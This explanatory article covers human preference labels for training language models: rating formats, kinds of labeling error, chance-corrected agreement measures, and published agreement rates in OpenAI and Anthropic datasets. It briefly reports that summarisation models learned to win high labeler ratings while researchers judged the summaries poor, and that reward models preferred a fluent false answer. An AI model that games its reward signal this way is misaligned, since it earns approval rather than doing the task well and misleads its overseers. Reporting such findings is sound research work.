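# How often human raters of language model outputs disagree, and how often they are wrong

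## How people rate model outputs and when a rating is wrong

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to write by predicting the next word in large amounts of text. This makes them fluent but does not make them follow instructions, tell the truth or avoid causing harm, so developers ask people to judge what the models write and train the models further on those judgments. Developers also rely on human judgments to evaluate finished models. The people who do this work are usually called raters, labelers or annotators. They may be crowdworkers paid by the task, contractors, the researchers themselves or experts in some field.

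In much of this work, a rater reads a prompt and two answers and decides which answer is better. The record of that choice is a preference label, and a preference dataset is a collection of prompts, answer pairs and preference labels. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it easier to recognise the better of two answers than to write a good one, and because many requests have no correct answer to check against. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, where someone has to judge which is better because it can't be proved.

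### The path of a preference label

One label from a public dataset of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, shows the steps. Someone was chatting with an early model about ideas for dates. The model had mentioned Scrabble and poker, and the person replied that board games were a great idea and asked whether it would recommend any others. In one answer, the model claimed to be an expert on board games and offered to create a customised game for the couple. In the other, it suggested dancing, a visit to the beach, a long walk or cooking together. The rater chose the first answer. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reprints the exchange.

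*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected such labels. The same crowdworker who typed a message also read two answers to it, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. In separate conversations, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer. The rater also indicated how strong the preference was. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, the scale had eight steps and no midpoint, so raters could not record a tie. Anthropic left out the comparisons with the weakest preferences and stored the rest as a plain choice of one answer over the other, giving moderate and strong preferences equal weight.

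Other teams set up the choice differently. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt at once. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so one person could produce up to 36 labels from a single prompt. OpenAI encouraged raters to mark similar answers as tied, then dropped the ties before training.

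Each training example contains a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. "Chosen" means only that the rater preferred that answer to the other. Lambert notes that both answers may be correct, or neither.

The next step turns labels into scores. A reward model is a model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number; Anthropic's researchers call it a preference model. Developers train it to give the chosen answer a higher number than the rejected one. The standard formula, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, converts the gap between two scores *r* into a probability:

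P(rater prefers the chosen answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of this probability.

A mistaken label penalises a reward model most heavily when the model would otherwise have ranked the pair correctly. Suppose that a reward model has learned from thousands of other conversations to favour answers that address the question, and that it scores the rejected answer about dancing and beaches two points higher than the chosen one. The penalty is about 2.1, but it would have been about 0.13 if the rater had chosen that answer. The formula applies the same penalty whether the label is a mistake or a surprising but sound judgment.

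In the last stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model replaces the rater. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty that keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point. Ouyang and colleagues used prompts without human labels at this stage, so a rater's choice between two answers also affects answers that no rater has read. Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, train the language model directly on the chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model, but they depend on the same labels.

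Most preference labels are never checked by a second person, and for many of them an outsider cannot find a second opinion in the data. Ouyang and colleagues state that, because of the cost, most of their comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each. In PRISM, a dataset with participants from 75 countries, each conversation belongs to one participant, so no two people rate the same item. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that few datasets have several raters per item and keep their individual labels, and notes that HelpSteer2, another well-known collection, publishes only combined scores without rater identities.

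### Scores, harm ratings and answer keys

Raters also score answers one at a time on a quality scale, such as the 1 to 7 scale that OpenAI's contractors used. Unlike a comparison, scores can show that two answers are both bad. But one rater may give a 5 where another gives a 6, even when both would put the answers in the same order.

Harm ratings record whether an answer is dangerous, abusive or otherwise unfit to give. Some are yes-or-no flags for particular faults, such as violent content or harmful advice. Others measure degree, like OpenAI's toxicity scale, which runs from 0 ("not at all toxic") to 2 ("unambiguously toxic"). Its middle step covers text that is slightly toxic or that some people could consider toxic, so the scale's definition allows for disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked raters whether an answer was potentially harmful, but stopped because raters had to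 speculate too much about how somebody would eventually use the text.

Developers also test models on fixed sets of questions, using an answer key instead of ratings. The key lists the answers that the test treats as correct. People usually write or approve it before any model takes the test, and a program then counts the matches. An error in the key affects the scoring of every model that takes the test. If the key gives B when the correct answer is C, a model that answers B gets the point and one that answers C does not.

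### Four cases that leave the same record

A **slip** is a wrong label that the rater would correct on a second look. The label on the date ideas looks like one. Yeh and colleagues judged the rejected answer clearly better because it offered the user something to do. Even if the user wanted more board games, the chosen answer did not name one. The rater may have skimmed or clicked on the wrong side. *VariErr NLI* (2024) applies the idea of a second look to a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators explain their labels and later judge whether the explanations, including their own, are valid.

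**A difference of taste.** In another exchange from Anthropic's data, a user wants more places to visit in San Diego. One answer suggests Legoland and the zoo, and the other suggests shopping in North Park and the local craft beer. A parent of small children and a beer drinker would choose differently, and neither would be wrong. The user's circumstances might determine which answer is better, but the conversation does not include them. Raters can also differ over what makes an answer good. When a user asks for a program that reads e-books aloud, one answer asks about budget and format, while the other names products immediately. The choice depends on whether the rater values precision or speed.

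A **misled rater** reads with care and chooses sincerely but is wrong about the facts. Bai and colleagues give a test case in which a user asks how American presidential elections work. One answer admits ignorance and suggests a Google search. The other is a fluent explanation that cites a government website but gives the number of electors as 270 and the votes needed to win as at least 250. There are 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270 votes to win. The researchers wrote this example by hand, and Anthropic's reward models, not human raters, scored the false answer higher, but a rater who didn't have the figures in mind could easily make the same mistake. Anthropic did not expect its crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred answers with web links that did not work. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking and Blunsom, 2023) treats an assertive tone as another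 possible source of such mistakes.

Some comparisons have no right label. In one, a user who is planning to rob a neighbour's house asks whether to go late at night. One answer weighs up the neighbours' habits and the best time to strike, while the other advises the user to be very quiet and adds that it is "worth a try". A rater who must choose the more helpful and honest answer has no good choice, and Yeh and colleagues argue that without a "both are bad" option the choice becomes arbitrary. Raters have the same difficulty when two answers are equally good, or when an exchange is too slight to have a preference about. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of generic greetings, which raters must still rate although they may have no view. Some teams let raters decline to pick a winner. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context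 Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators can answer A, B, "tie" or "both bad / cannot judge".

In a dataset of single forced choices, all four cases appear as one chosen and one rejected answer. Suppose a hundred people rate a pair and split evenly. They might all find the choice close and decide differently on another day. Fifty might firmly prefer A and the other fifty B. Or none of them might have a preference, and they chose only because the form required an answer. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish these situations, however many raters take part, because the choices reveal only the group's average leaning.

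Their proof also points to two remedies. If the same people rate the pair twice, researchers can identify the camps with firm preferences, because their members repeat their choices. If raters may abstain, people without a preference can say so. Neither remedy exposes misled raters, who may well give the same wrong answer both times and see no reason to abstain. Finding their errors requires information from outside the ratings.

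### Wrong by what standard

A label is an error if a stated standard, more reliable than the original rating, shows that it is wrong. A count of errors is only as good as that standard. The least strict standard is to have the same rater check the label again. This catches slips, but a rater who was misled will often confirm the original choice.

The cheapest outside standard for a rating is a second rater. If only one label can be correct and two people disagree, at least one of them is wrong, though the disagreement does not show which. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) also treats disagreement as a possible sign of error under the same condition. The San Diego pair does not meet that condition, so disagreement about it does not indicate an error. Two raters can also agree and both be wrong, because both can believe the same confident falsehood.

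Taking the majority view of several raters reduces the effect of individual slips, but it costs several times as much as using one rater. It cannot correct a mistake that most people make, and on a matter of taste it treats the smaller group's preference as an error. Ouyang and colleagues add that when a text mainly affects a minority group, the members of that group may deserve more weight than an average gives them. With an even number of raters, there may be no majority. In MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts rate every pair, an arbitrary rule has to break the tie whenever the two members of either group disagree.

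Many teams judge raters' labels against those of the researchers who designed the task. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI selected their contractors partly by how often they agreed with the researchers' own labels. The researchers wrote the instructions, so they know what the labels are supposed to capture. But agreement with them shows only that a rater has understood the assignment, which may not match what users want. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were training their models towards their own preferences as well as their contractors'.

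Experts are best suited to rating answers in medicine, law or advanced mathematics, where an ordinary rater cannot spot the errors in a polished answer. But experts are expensive and scarce, and they can disagree with each other. Their expertise is also limited to their subject. A physician can establish that a dose is wrong, but is no better qualified than other raters to judge whether the warning should sound brisk or gentle.

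A model can check more labels than any group of experts could, and on many factual questions it can draw on more knowledge than the rater had. Yeh and colleagues note that a model's verdict may depend on the order of the two answers, may change between runs when the answers are close, and may be justified with invented facts. A reward model trained on human labels also learns the raters' systematic mistakes, so it is better at finding individual labels that depart from the raters' pattern than at finding errors in the pattern itself.

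Proofs, reliable sources and automatic checks come closest to settling a question. A program can run a piece of code or check the answer to a sum, and an official source can confirm the number of electors. But sources can be mistaken or out of date, and a check covers only the property it tests. Lambert's example is a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A few lines of code can verify the letters, but a person still has to read the poem to judge whether it is any good.

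## What an agreement rate says about errors

The simplest measure of agreement between two raters is the agreement rate, the share of items to which they give the same label. If two raters compare 200 pairs of answers and prefer the same answer in 146 of them, their agreement rate is 73%. With more than two raters, researchers usually compute the rate for each pair of raters and average the results.

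An agreement rate is hard to interpret by itself, because people who label at random also agree some of the time. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, explain that the amount of chance agreement depends on the number of categories and how often raters use each one. Two raters who choose at random between two equally likely labels will agree on half the items, and with three labels they will agree on a third. If there are two labels and both raters choose the same one 95% of the time, they will agree on 90.5% of items by chance (0.95² + 0.05²), so an observed rate of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

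### Correcting for chance

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced the most common correction in 1960. Cohen's kappa is

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

where *a* is the observed agreement rate and *e* is the rate that two raters would reach if each handed out labels at random, in the proportions that he or she actually used. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for anything lower.

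Artstein and Poesio work through a small case, in which two people sort 100 utterances from dialogues into statements and requests for information:

| | Rater A: statement | Rater A: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater B: statement** | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **Rater B: request** | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The raters agree on 20 + 50 = 70 utterances, so *a* is 0.70. Rater A used "statement" 30% of the time and rater B 40%, so both would choose it by chance for 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% of utterances. Both would choose "request" by chance for 0.70 × 0.60 = 42%. Adding these gives *e* = 0.54, and kappa is 0.16 / 0.46, or about 0.35. The raters therefore achieved roughly a third of the possible agreement beyond chance.

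Kappa can fall close to zero when nearly all items belong to one category. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters filled in a checklist from extracts of medical records. On one item they agreed 97% of the time, but the chance-corrected figure was 0.027. Almost every answer was the same, so a few different answers were enough to leave almost no agreement beyond chance.

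Harm ratings often have this problem, since most answers that ordinary users receive are harmless. If two raters each label both harmful and harmless answers correctly 90% of the time, and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 82% of answers. Kappa is 0.64 if half the answers are harmful, but about 0.25 if only 5% are, although the raters are just as accurate. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, warn that accurate raters can have low chance-corrected agreement when one label is much more common than the others. Kappas for harm flags and preference labels are therefore not directly comparable.

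### Ordered scales and larger groups

Plain kappa counts all disagreements equally, so on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", a one-step difference counts as much as a complete reversal. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a weight that grows with the distance between the two ratings. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the weighted disagreement expected by chance. A two-step difference counts twice as much as a one-step difference with linear weights, and four times as much with quadratic weights.

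The choice of weights makes a large difference to kappa. For example, two raters might grade 100 answers on a toxicity scale from 0 to 2, each giving 50 zeros, 35 ones and 15 twos. They give the same grade to 70 answers and differ by one step on the other 30. Unweighted kappa is then 0.50, linearly weighted kappa is 0.60 and quadratically weighted kappa is 0.72. So a weighted kappa means little unless the researchers state the weights.

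Fleiss's kappa extends the correction to more than two raters. For each item, it takes the share of rater pairs that agree. Four raters form six pairs, so a 3–1 split counts as 50% agreement and a 2–2 split as 33%. The average over all items is the observed agreement. The chance level comes from the label frequencies of the whole group rather than of each rater. For the 100 utterances above, pooling the frequencies lowers the result only from 0.35 to 0.34. Fleiss's kappa needs the same number of ratings for every item and ignores the order of the categories.

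Krippendorff's alpha doesn't have those restrictions. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha can handle unordered categories, rankings and numerical scores because researchers choose how to measure the distance between two labels. It also works when ratings are missing, which matters for preference data because the raters and their number often vary from item to item. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* recommends alpha over Fleiss's kappa when ratings are missing or the categories have an order. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) describes alpha and Fleiss's kappa as the most flexible measures for unordered labels when the numbers of raters and categories vary.

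Social scientists customarily rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.8. Preference labels rarely come near those levels.

### Two-way choices and ties

In a plain comparison of two answers, the labels "A" and "B" only record where each answer appeared on the screen. If the developers shuffle the positions, each label is the better choice about half the time, so the chance level is 50% and kappa becomes 2*a* − 1. An agreement rate of 73% then gives a kappa of 0.46, and 63% gives 0.26. Even if both raters chose the left-hand answer 60% of the time, 73% agreement would give a kappa of 0.44.

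The statisticians Landis and Koch published a scale in 1977 on which 0.46 counts as "moderate" agreement and 0.26 as "fair", but they offered no evidence for their cut-offs.

Ties have a much larger effect. Imagine two raters who may answer "A", "B" or "tie" on 100 pairs. On 63 pairs both pick a winner, and they pick the same one 46 times. On 32 pairs only one of them declares a tie, and on 5 pairs both do. The agreement rate depends on what the researchers do with these records:

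| Treatment of ties | Agreement rate |
|---|---|
| Leave out every pair on which either rater declared a tie | 73% |
| Count a tie against a winner as half an agreement | 67% |
| Forbid ties, so that raters without a preference flip a coin | about 65% |
| Count "tie" as a third label that must match exactly | 51% |

The raters are the same in each row. Leaving out ties raises the agreement rate because it removes the closest comparisons. Counting "tie" as a third label makes agreement harder, but it also lowers the agreement expected by chance, in this case to about 36%. Kappa, which corrects for chance, is still lower with the third label (0.24) than with ties left out (0.46).

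### From agreement to an error rate

None of these statistics gives the probability that a particular label is wrong. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* similarly notes that, for medical measurements, kappa is not easy to interpret as the precision of a single observation. Estimating error from agreement requires assumptions about how raters make mistakes.

Assume that every comparison has a right answer, that each rater finds it with the same probability *p*, and that one rater's mistakes have nothing to do with the other's. The raters agree if both are right, which has probability *p*², or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *p*)². So the agreement rate is

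a = p² + (1 − p)²

Multiplying out gives 2*p*² − 2*p* + 1 = *a*, and solving for *p* gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

With agreement of 73%, the square root is 0.68 and *p* is 0.84, so each rater is wrong about 16% of the time. Both raters are right on about 70% of pairs, both are wrong on nearly 3%, and they disagree on the remaining 27%. Each rater is wrong in half of those disagreements, which together with the pairs both get wrong make up the 16%. At 63% agreement, the same formula gives an error rate of about 24%.

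The quadratic equation has another solution, with a minus sign in front of the root, in which the raters are wrong 84% of the time. The agreement rate alone cannot rule this out because, as Passonneau and Carpenter note, two people who always chose the wrong label would agree perfectly. Ruling it out requires assuming that the raters do better than a coin flip, which is usually reasonable.

The 16% error estimate also assumes that both raters are equally accurate. If one rater is always right and the other is right 73% of the time, they still agree on 73% of pairs, but their average error rate is 13.5%. Small samples add uncertainty. If two raters agree on 73 of 100 pairs, the 95% range is about 64% to 82% for their true agreement rate and about 10% to 23% for the implied error rate. With 1,000 pairs and the same agreement rate, the range for the error rate would be about 14% to 18%. Passonneau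 and Carpenter say that researchers rarely report such ranges for agreement statistics.

In 1989 Perreault and Leigh, writing for marketing researchers, proposed a way to infer one rater's reliability from the agreement of two. Their index estimates the share of items that a typical rater codes reliably. For a two-way choice it is √(2*a* − 1), the same root as above. At 73% agreement the index is 0.68, and a rater who guesses on the other 32% of items will be right about 84% of the time overall.

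Gwet (2014), a statistician who writes on agreement measures, objects to Perreault and Leigh squaring the index to find how often two judges are both reliable. Squaring is valid only if the judges are reliable independently of each other. Otherwise, the calculation requires the probability that the second judge is reliable on an item when the first one is, which the agreement rate does not provide. The objection applies equally to the formula for *p*, since most people find the same comparisons easy and the same ones close.

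### Certain items and coin flips

Taking that dependence to its extreme leads to a different model. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, divide items into easy ones, on which all raters agree, and hard ones, on which each rater flips a coin. If *c* is the share of easy items, two raters agree on all of those and on half of the rest:

a = c + (1 − c) / 2, so c = 2a − 1

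For a balanced two-way choice, this equals kappa. Under this model, 72% agreement means that raters are certain on 44% of items and guess at random on the other 56%. Half of those guesses match, which accounts for 28 of the 72 percentage points, so nearly four in ten agreements between two raters happen by chance.

The table applies both models to a range of agreement rates:

| Agreement rate | Kappa | Independent errors: each rater is wrong on | Coin flips: raters guess on |
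|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 28% | 80% |
| 63% | 0.26 | 24% | 74% |
| 72% | 0.44 | 17% | 56% |
| 73% | 0.46 | 16% | 54% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 11% | 40% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 5% | 20% |

Under the coin-flip model, 72% agreement is consistent with error rates of both 28% and zero, depending on whether the hard items have a right answer. If they do, but the raters can't tell which answer it is, half the guesses are wrong and each rater mislabels 28% of all items. If the two answers on the hard items are equally good, none of the guesses is wrong.

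Beigman Klebanov and Beigman devised the model to find out how far agreed labels can be trusted. In their example, two people label 1,000 items and agree on 900, for a kappa of 0.8, which most researchers in their field would consider good. But the two probably also agreed by luck on about 100 items, so around 11% of the agreed labels would be noise. To be 95% confident that at least 95% of the agreed labels are clean, the raters could disagree on no more than 33 of the 1,000 items. Adding raters helps considerably, because five raters who each flipped a coin would all agree only one time in 16.

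They had seen some evidence of coin-flipping in their work on metaphors, where people who returned to a text after four to eight weeks withdrew some of their earlier markings. Still, they call the model a simplification, since items may have several degrees of difficulty and raters can make mistakes on easy ones.

### A test with majorities of three

It takes at least three labels per item to tell which model is closer to the truth. With two labels, either model can reproduce any agreement rate above 50%, but the models predict different results when three raters vote.

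If raters' errors are independent, a majority vote corrects many of them. A majority of three is right if all three or exactly two raters are right, which has probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that each rater is right. If each rater is right 83% of the time, the majority is right 92% of the time. But voting doesn't help if raters are flipping coins, because the majority is still right only half the time.

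*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI's early work on summaries of Reddit posts, reports that the hired labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. On comparisons that several of them had labeled, a single label matched the researchers' choice 72% of the time, and the majority of three labels matched it 77% of the time. The team left out comparisons on which a labeler or researcher had expressed no preference.

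The prediction has to allow for errors by the researchers too. If errors are independent, 72% agreement among the labelers means that each is right 83% of the time. The labelers also matched the researchers 72% of the time, so the researchers must have been right equally often. The majority then matches a researcher when both are right (0.92 × 0.83) or both are wrong (0.08 × 0.17), or about 78% of the time. If labelers instead flip coins on the hard items, the majority matches the researchers on the 44% of items that are certain and on half of the remaining 56%, so the rate stays at 72%. It would stay there even if the researchers knew the right answer to every hard item, because a coin flip matches any fixed answer half the time.

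The observed 77% is close to the 78% predicted for independent errors and five points above the prediction for coin flips. Stiennon and colleagues do not give a margin of error for this figure, but the agreement rates for which they give one have standard errors of 2 to 4 points. The result is therefore evidence against pure coin-flipping, though not conclusive, and the difference between 77% and 78% is too small to detect.

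It also does not show that errors are spread evenly over the items. Suppose that raters choose at random on a fifth of the comparisons and are right 87% of the time on the rest, with independent errors. This mixture also produces agreement of 72% and a match of 77% for the majority of three. It seems more realistic than either pure model, because some pairs of summaries are bound to be nearly equal in quality. The error rate is about 10% if the comparisons decided at random have no right answer, and about 20% if they do.

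The two pure models still give limits on the error rate. If raters drawn at random from one pool agree 72% of the time, their error rate is between 17% and 28%. This range assumes that every comparison has a right answer, that raters are at least as accurate as a coin flip on each one, and that their mistakes on a given comparison are independent. The error rate is lowest when all comparisons are equally difficult, and highest when raters guess at random on some comparisons and are always right on the rest. When errors are concentrated on a few hard comparisons, two raters are more likely to make the same mistake, so it takes more errors to produce the same amount of disagreement.

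### Popular answers and shared mistakes

All of these error rates assume there is a right answer, but the same formula holds without one. Let *p* be the share of people who prefer the more popular of two answers. Two people chosen at random will both prefer it with probability *p*², and both prefer the other with probability (1 − *p*)². The 17% error rate could therefore instead be the share of people who prefer the less popular answer.

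In the San Diego example, if 83% of people prefer the answer with Legoland and 17% the one with craft beer, two raters will agree 72% of the time without anyone making a mistake. Comparing the majority of three people with a fourth can't distinguish these differences in preference from independent errors, because the majority matches the fourth person's choice 78% of the time in either case. The rise from 72% to 77% in the summarisation data is therefore evidence that the raters lean the same way on many comparisons, but not that the minority is mistaken.

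Shared mistakes distort the estimate in the other direction. If two raters are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will pick the wrong one of two labels on only 4% of items. But Passonneau and Carpenter point out that raters make the same mistake more often when they share a bias or when an item is difficult for everyone. In a project to mark names in text, annotators tended to overlook the same hard-to-recognise names, and so agreed on wrong labels.

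Estimating error rates from agreement can be misleading when raters make the same mistakes. If raters make independent errors on 16% of comparisons, they agree on 73%. Suppose a tenth of those comparisons are replaced with pairs in which every rater wrongly prefers a fluent but false answer. Agreement rises to about 76%, so the error rate estimated by assuming independent errors falls to 14%, while the actual error rate rises to about 24%.

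When many people label each item, statisticians have better tools than a single agreement rate. Passonneau and Carpenter use a model that Dawid and Skene developed in 1979 to reconcile patient histories taken by different doctors. It estimates how often each rater confuses one category with another, how common each category is, and how likely each label is to be correct. In one of their examples, two raters choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2. The model gives category 1 a probability of only 11%, because category 2 is four times as common, the first two raters often mistake it for category 1, and the third is more reliable.

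Most preference datasets have too few labels per item for such a model to work well. The model also estimates each rater's reliability from how the raters agree with one another, and it assumes that their errors are independent given the true category. Passonneau and Carpenter acknowledge that if too many raters consistently give wrong answers, the model cannot distinguish true labels from false ones. If most raters accept the same confidently stated mistake in an output, the model will treat their label as correct and give lower reliability estimates to the few who noticed the mistake.

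## Agreement rates in the main preference datasets

When two people separately choose the better of two answers, published agreement rates mostly run from about 62% to 77%. Most comparisons in the large datasets have only one label, so developers measured agreement by giving a small share of the pairs to several people or by labelling some pairs themselves. The rates depend on who the raters were and which answers they compared, and on how the developers chose raters and treated close calls.

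### Contractors who learned the researchers' standards

In OpenAI's work on summaries of Reddit posts, Stiennon and colleagues put a lot of effort into getting hired labelers and researchers to agree. They did this because models in an earlier project had learned to write summaries that labelers rated highly but researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues compared many summaries themselves and discussed disagreements with a few labelers before writing instructions for a larger group.

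New labelers came from the freelancing platform Upwork and two labeling companies. They did paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the labelers who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Later, the researchers drew 10–20% of each labeler's questions from a shared pool to keep measuring agreement and show labelers where they differed, and they dismissed the lowest performers.

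For each comparison, labelers wrote down what the summaries seemed to mean before they saw the post. They then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. The agreement rates do not reflect the degree of confidence.

The main result covers pairs of summaries from the same small model, because the researchers had labelled more of these than of any other kind. Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (standard error 2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (standard error 4 points), so the difference could easily be chance. By this measure, a trained contractor could stand in for a researcher about as well as another researcher could. Across all the training data, the estimated agreement between labelers and researchers was lower, at 73%.

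Agreement also depended on which summaries were compared. Researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries were random outputs of the same model trained with reinforcement learning. They agreed about 80% of the time when one summary came from a model without that training and the other was written by the post's author. Agreement between labelers and researchers ranged from 65% for the weakest labelers on the hardest pairs to 85% for the best labelers on the easiest pairs.

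The researchers agreed about 95% of the time on cases they had discussed. Discussion would probably not have resolved so many disagreements if most had come from fixed differences in taste. One person may have missed a detail in the post or forgotten that the instructions put accuracy above style. But people also defer to more confident colleagues, and two judgments are no longer independent after a discussion, so the 95% figure doesn't show how often either researcher was right beforehand.

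Stiennon and colleagues also tried to improve the reward model by removing doubtful labels. For each labeler, they found the confidence level above which they expected the labeler's choices to match their own 80% of the time. Labels below that level were less useful for training than the others, but removing them made the reward model worse. Leaving out the workers with the lowest agreement did not help either.

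A reward model trained on tens of thousands of labels can be accurate even if only 65% of them are right, because mistakes that go in both directions can average out. But the team measured the model's accuracy against other labels from the same workforce, so that accuracy would not reveal mistakes the raters shared.

Ouyang and colleagues used a similar approach for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early series of instruction-following models, but the task was much broader than summarisation. Labelers ranked answers to requests for stories, brainstorming, rewriting, factual answers and conversation. Most of the requests came from customers whose purposes the labelers had to guess.

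The team picked about 40 contractors with a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive texts and ranked answers, and the rough cut-off for each task was 75% agreement with the team's own choices. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate requests and stated which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

These labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). A second group, which came from the same companies but did not take the screening test or produce training data, agreed 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points). The margins are 95% ranges, so the gap is too large to be due to chance.

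This result does not show that screening lowers agreement, because the second group may have rated different material and the instructions changed during the project. The contractors had to prioritize helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. If a measurement mixes labels from before and after such a change, they can conflict even though every rater followed the instructions. The result does show that people can agree with one another at a high rate without first passing a test of agreement with researchers.

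Ties add some uncertainty to the two rates, because Ouyang and colleagues don't say how they counted pairs where one rater chose a tie and another chose a winner. That decision can change a rate by many percentage points, as in the earlier example of 100 pairs.

They also tested how well reward models could predict the choices of labelers they had not learned from. They divided the labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of choices in the held-out group and 72.4% in the groups they had trained on. The small difference suggests that the models had mostly learned preferences common to all the groups. Both figures are close to the rate at which one labeler matched another, but a predictor can exceed that rate. With agreement of 73%, a predictor that always named the more popular answer would match a single label between 73% and 84% of the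 time, depending on how unevenly the disagreements are spread over the pairs.

### Crowdworkers chosen for their writing

Anthropic selected its workers without looking at agreement. Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its answers well, and writing was simpler to check than labels. They began with American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk who had the site's "master" qualification. They reviewed the 20 or so most productive, who had supplied about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated. They also added people from Upwork after a similarly light check.

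Workers received examples of good and bad answers but largely decided for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful. The researchers hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with closely checked labels.

When Bai and colleagues measured agreement afterwards, they found that researchers and crowdworkers had chosen the same answer only about 63% of the time. They call this poor compared with the agreement in OpenAI's two projects.

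The measurement is rough because it rests on about 320 comparisons from the test set, which gives a 95% range of about 58% to 68% from sampling alone. The researchers also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. If the sample contained unusually hard pairs, the rate for the whole dataset would be higher. On the other hand, the dataset already excluded the comparisons on which workers had expressed the weakest preference, so the measurement left out many close calls.

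On the same sample, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it was trained on crowdworkers' labels. Training may have averaged out some individual mistakes. The reward model also did better than people on a separate set of comparisons for which Anthropic's researchers had decided in advance which answer was better. People chose that answer 75% of the time on average, while the reward model chose it 86% of the time.

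Some errors came from the design of the task. In early trials of one version, workers had to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and then choose the *less* harmful of its two answers. Some found these opposing goals confusing, which often led to errors in the data. For the main dataset, workers instead chose the more harmful answer, which is easier to remember while trying to provoke harmful behaviour.

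Anthropic tried having crowdworkers review one another's comparisons, but the agreement scores were a poor guide to the quality of a conversation. Choosing between two answers became harder as conversations became more sophisticated, and workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower scores. A developer who dismisses everyone with low agreement may therefore lose the people who ask the most demanding questions.

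Ordinary annotators may agree with specialists more than 63% of the time. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports an evaluation in which human annotators' scores were consistent with those of domain experts about 70% of the time. A group of AI annotators working together reached about 64%. If the experts were always right, the human annotators were wrong about 30% of the time, but if both groups made independent errors equally often, each was wrong about 18% of the time.

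### Harder choices between better answers

Anthropic collected its comparisons in three batches, and the answers improved from one to the next. The answers in the first batch came from a model that had not yet learned from human preferences. For the second, an early reward model picked the best of several candidate answers, usually 16. The answers in the third came from models trained by reinforcement learning, and Anthropic replaced these models about once a week. A final reward model, trained on all three batches, correctly predicted the worker's choice on 74% of test pairs from the first batch, 70% from the second and 67% from the third.

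These figures measure how well a reward model predicts people's choices, not how often people agree with each other, but disagreement between people limits them because no model can predict a random choice. Bai and colleagues conclude that choosing between better answers is harder. They suggest several reasons why a reward model does worse when both answers are good. Telling good answers apart may take more skill, their quality may be more similar than that of two random answers, and the training data may contain few of them. A smaller difference in quality would affect both people and the reward model, while a shortage of training examples would hurt the reward model without making people disagree more.

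A change of task may also explain part of the decline. The first batch had 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 from attempts to provoke harm. The second had 52,000 and 2,000, and the third had 22,000 and none. If the test sets had the same composition, the later ones differed from the first in task as well as difficulty.

The Reddit summaries provide more direct evidence, because the researchers themselves agreed less often when comparing two summaries from a model trained by reinforcement learning. But those summaries were similar as well as good, because they came from the same model. Developers can avoid some of this difficulty by pairing answers from different models, which tends to raise agreement even if the raters are no better.

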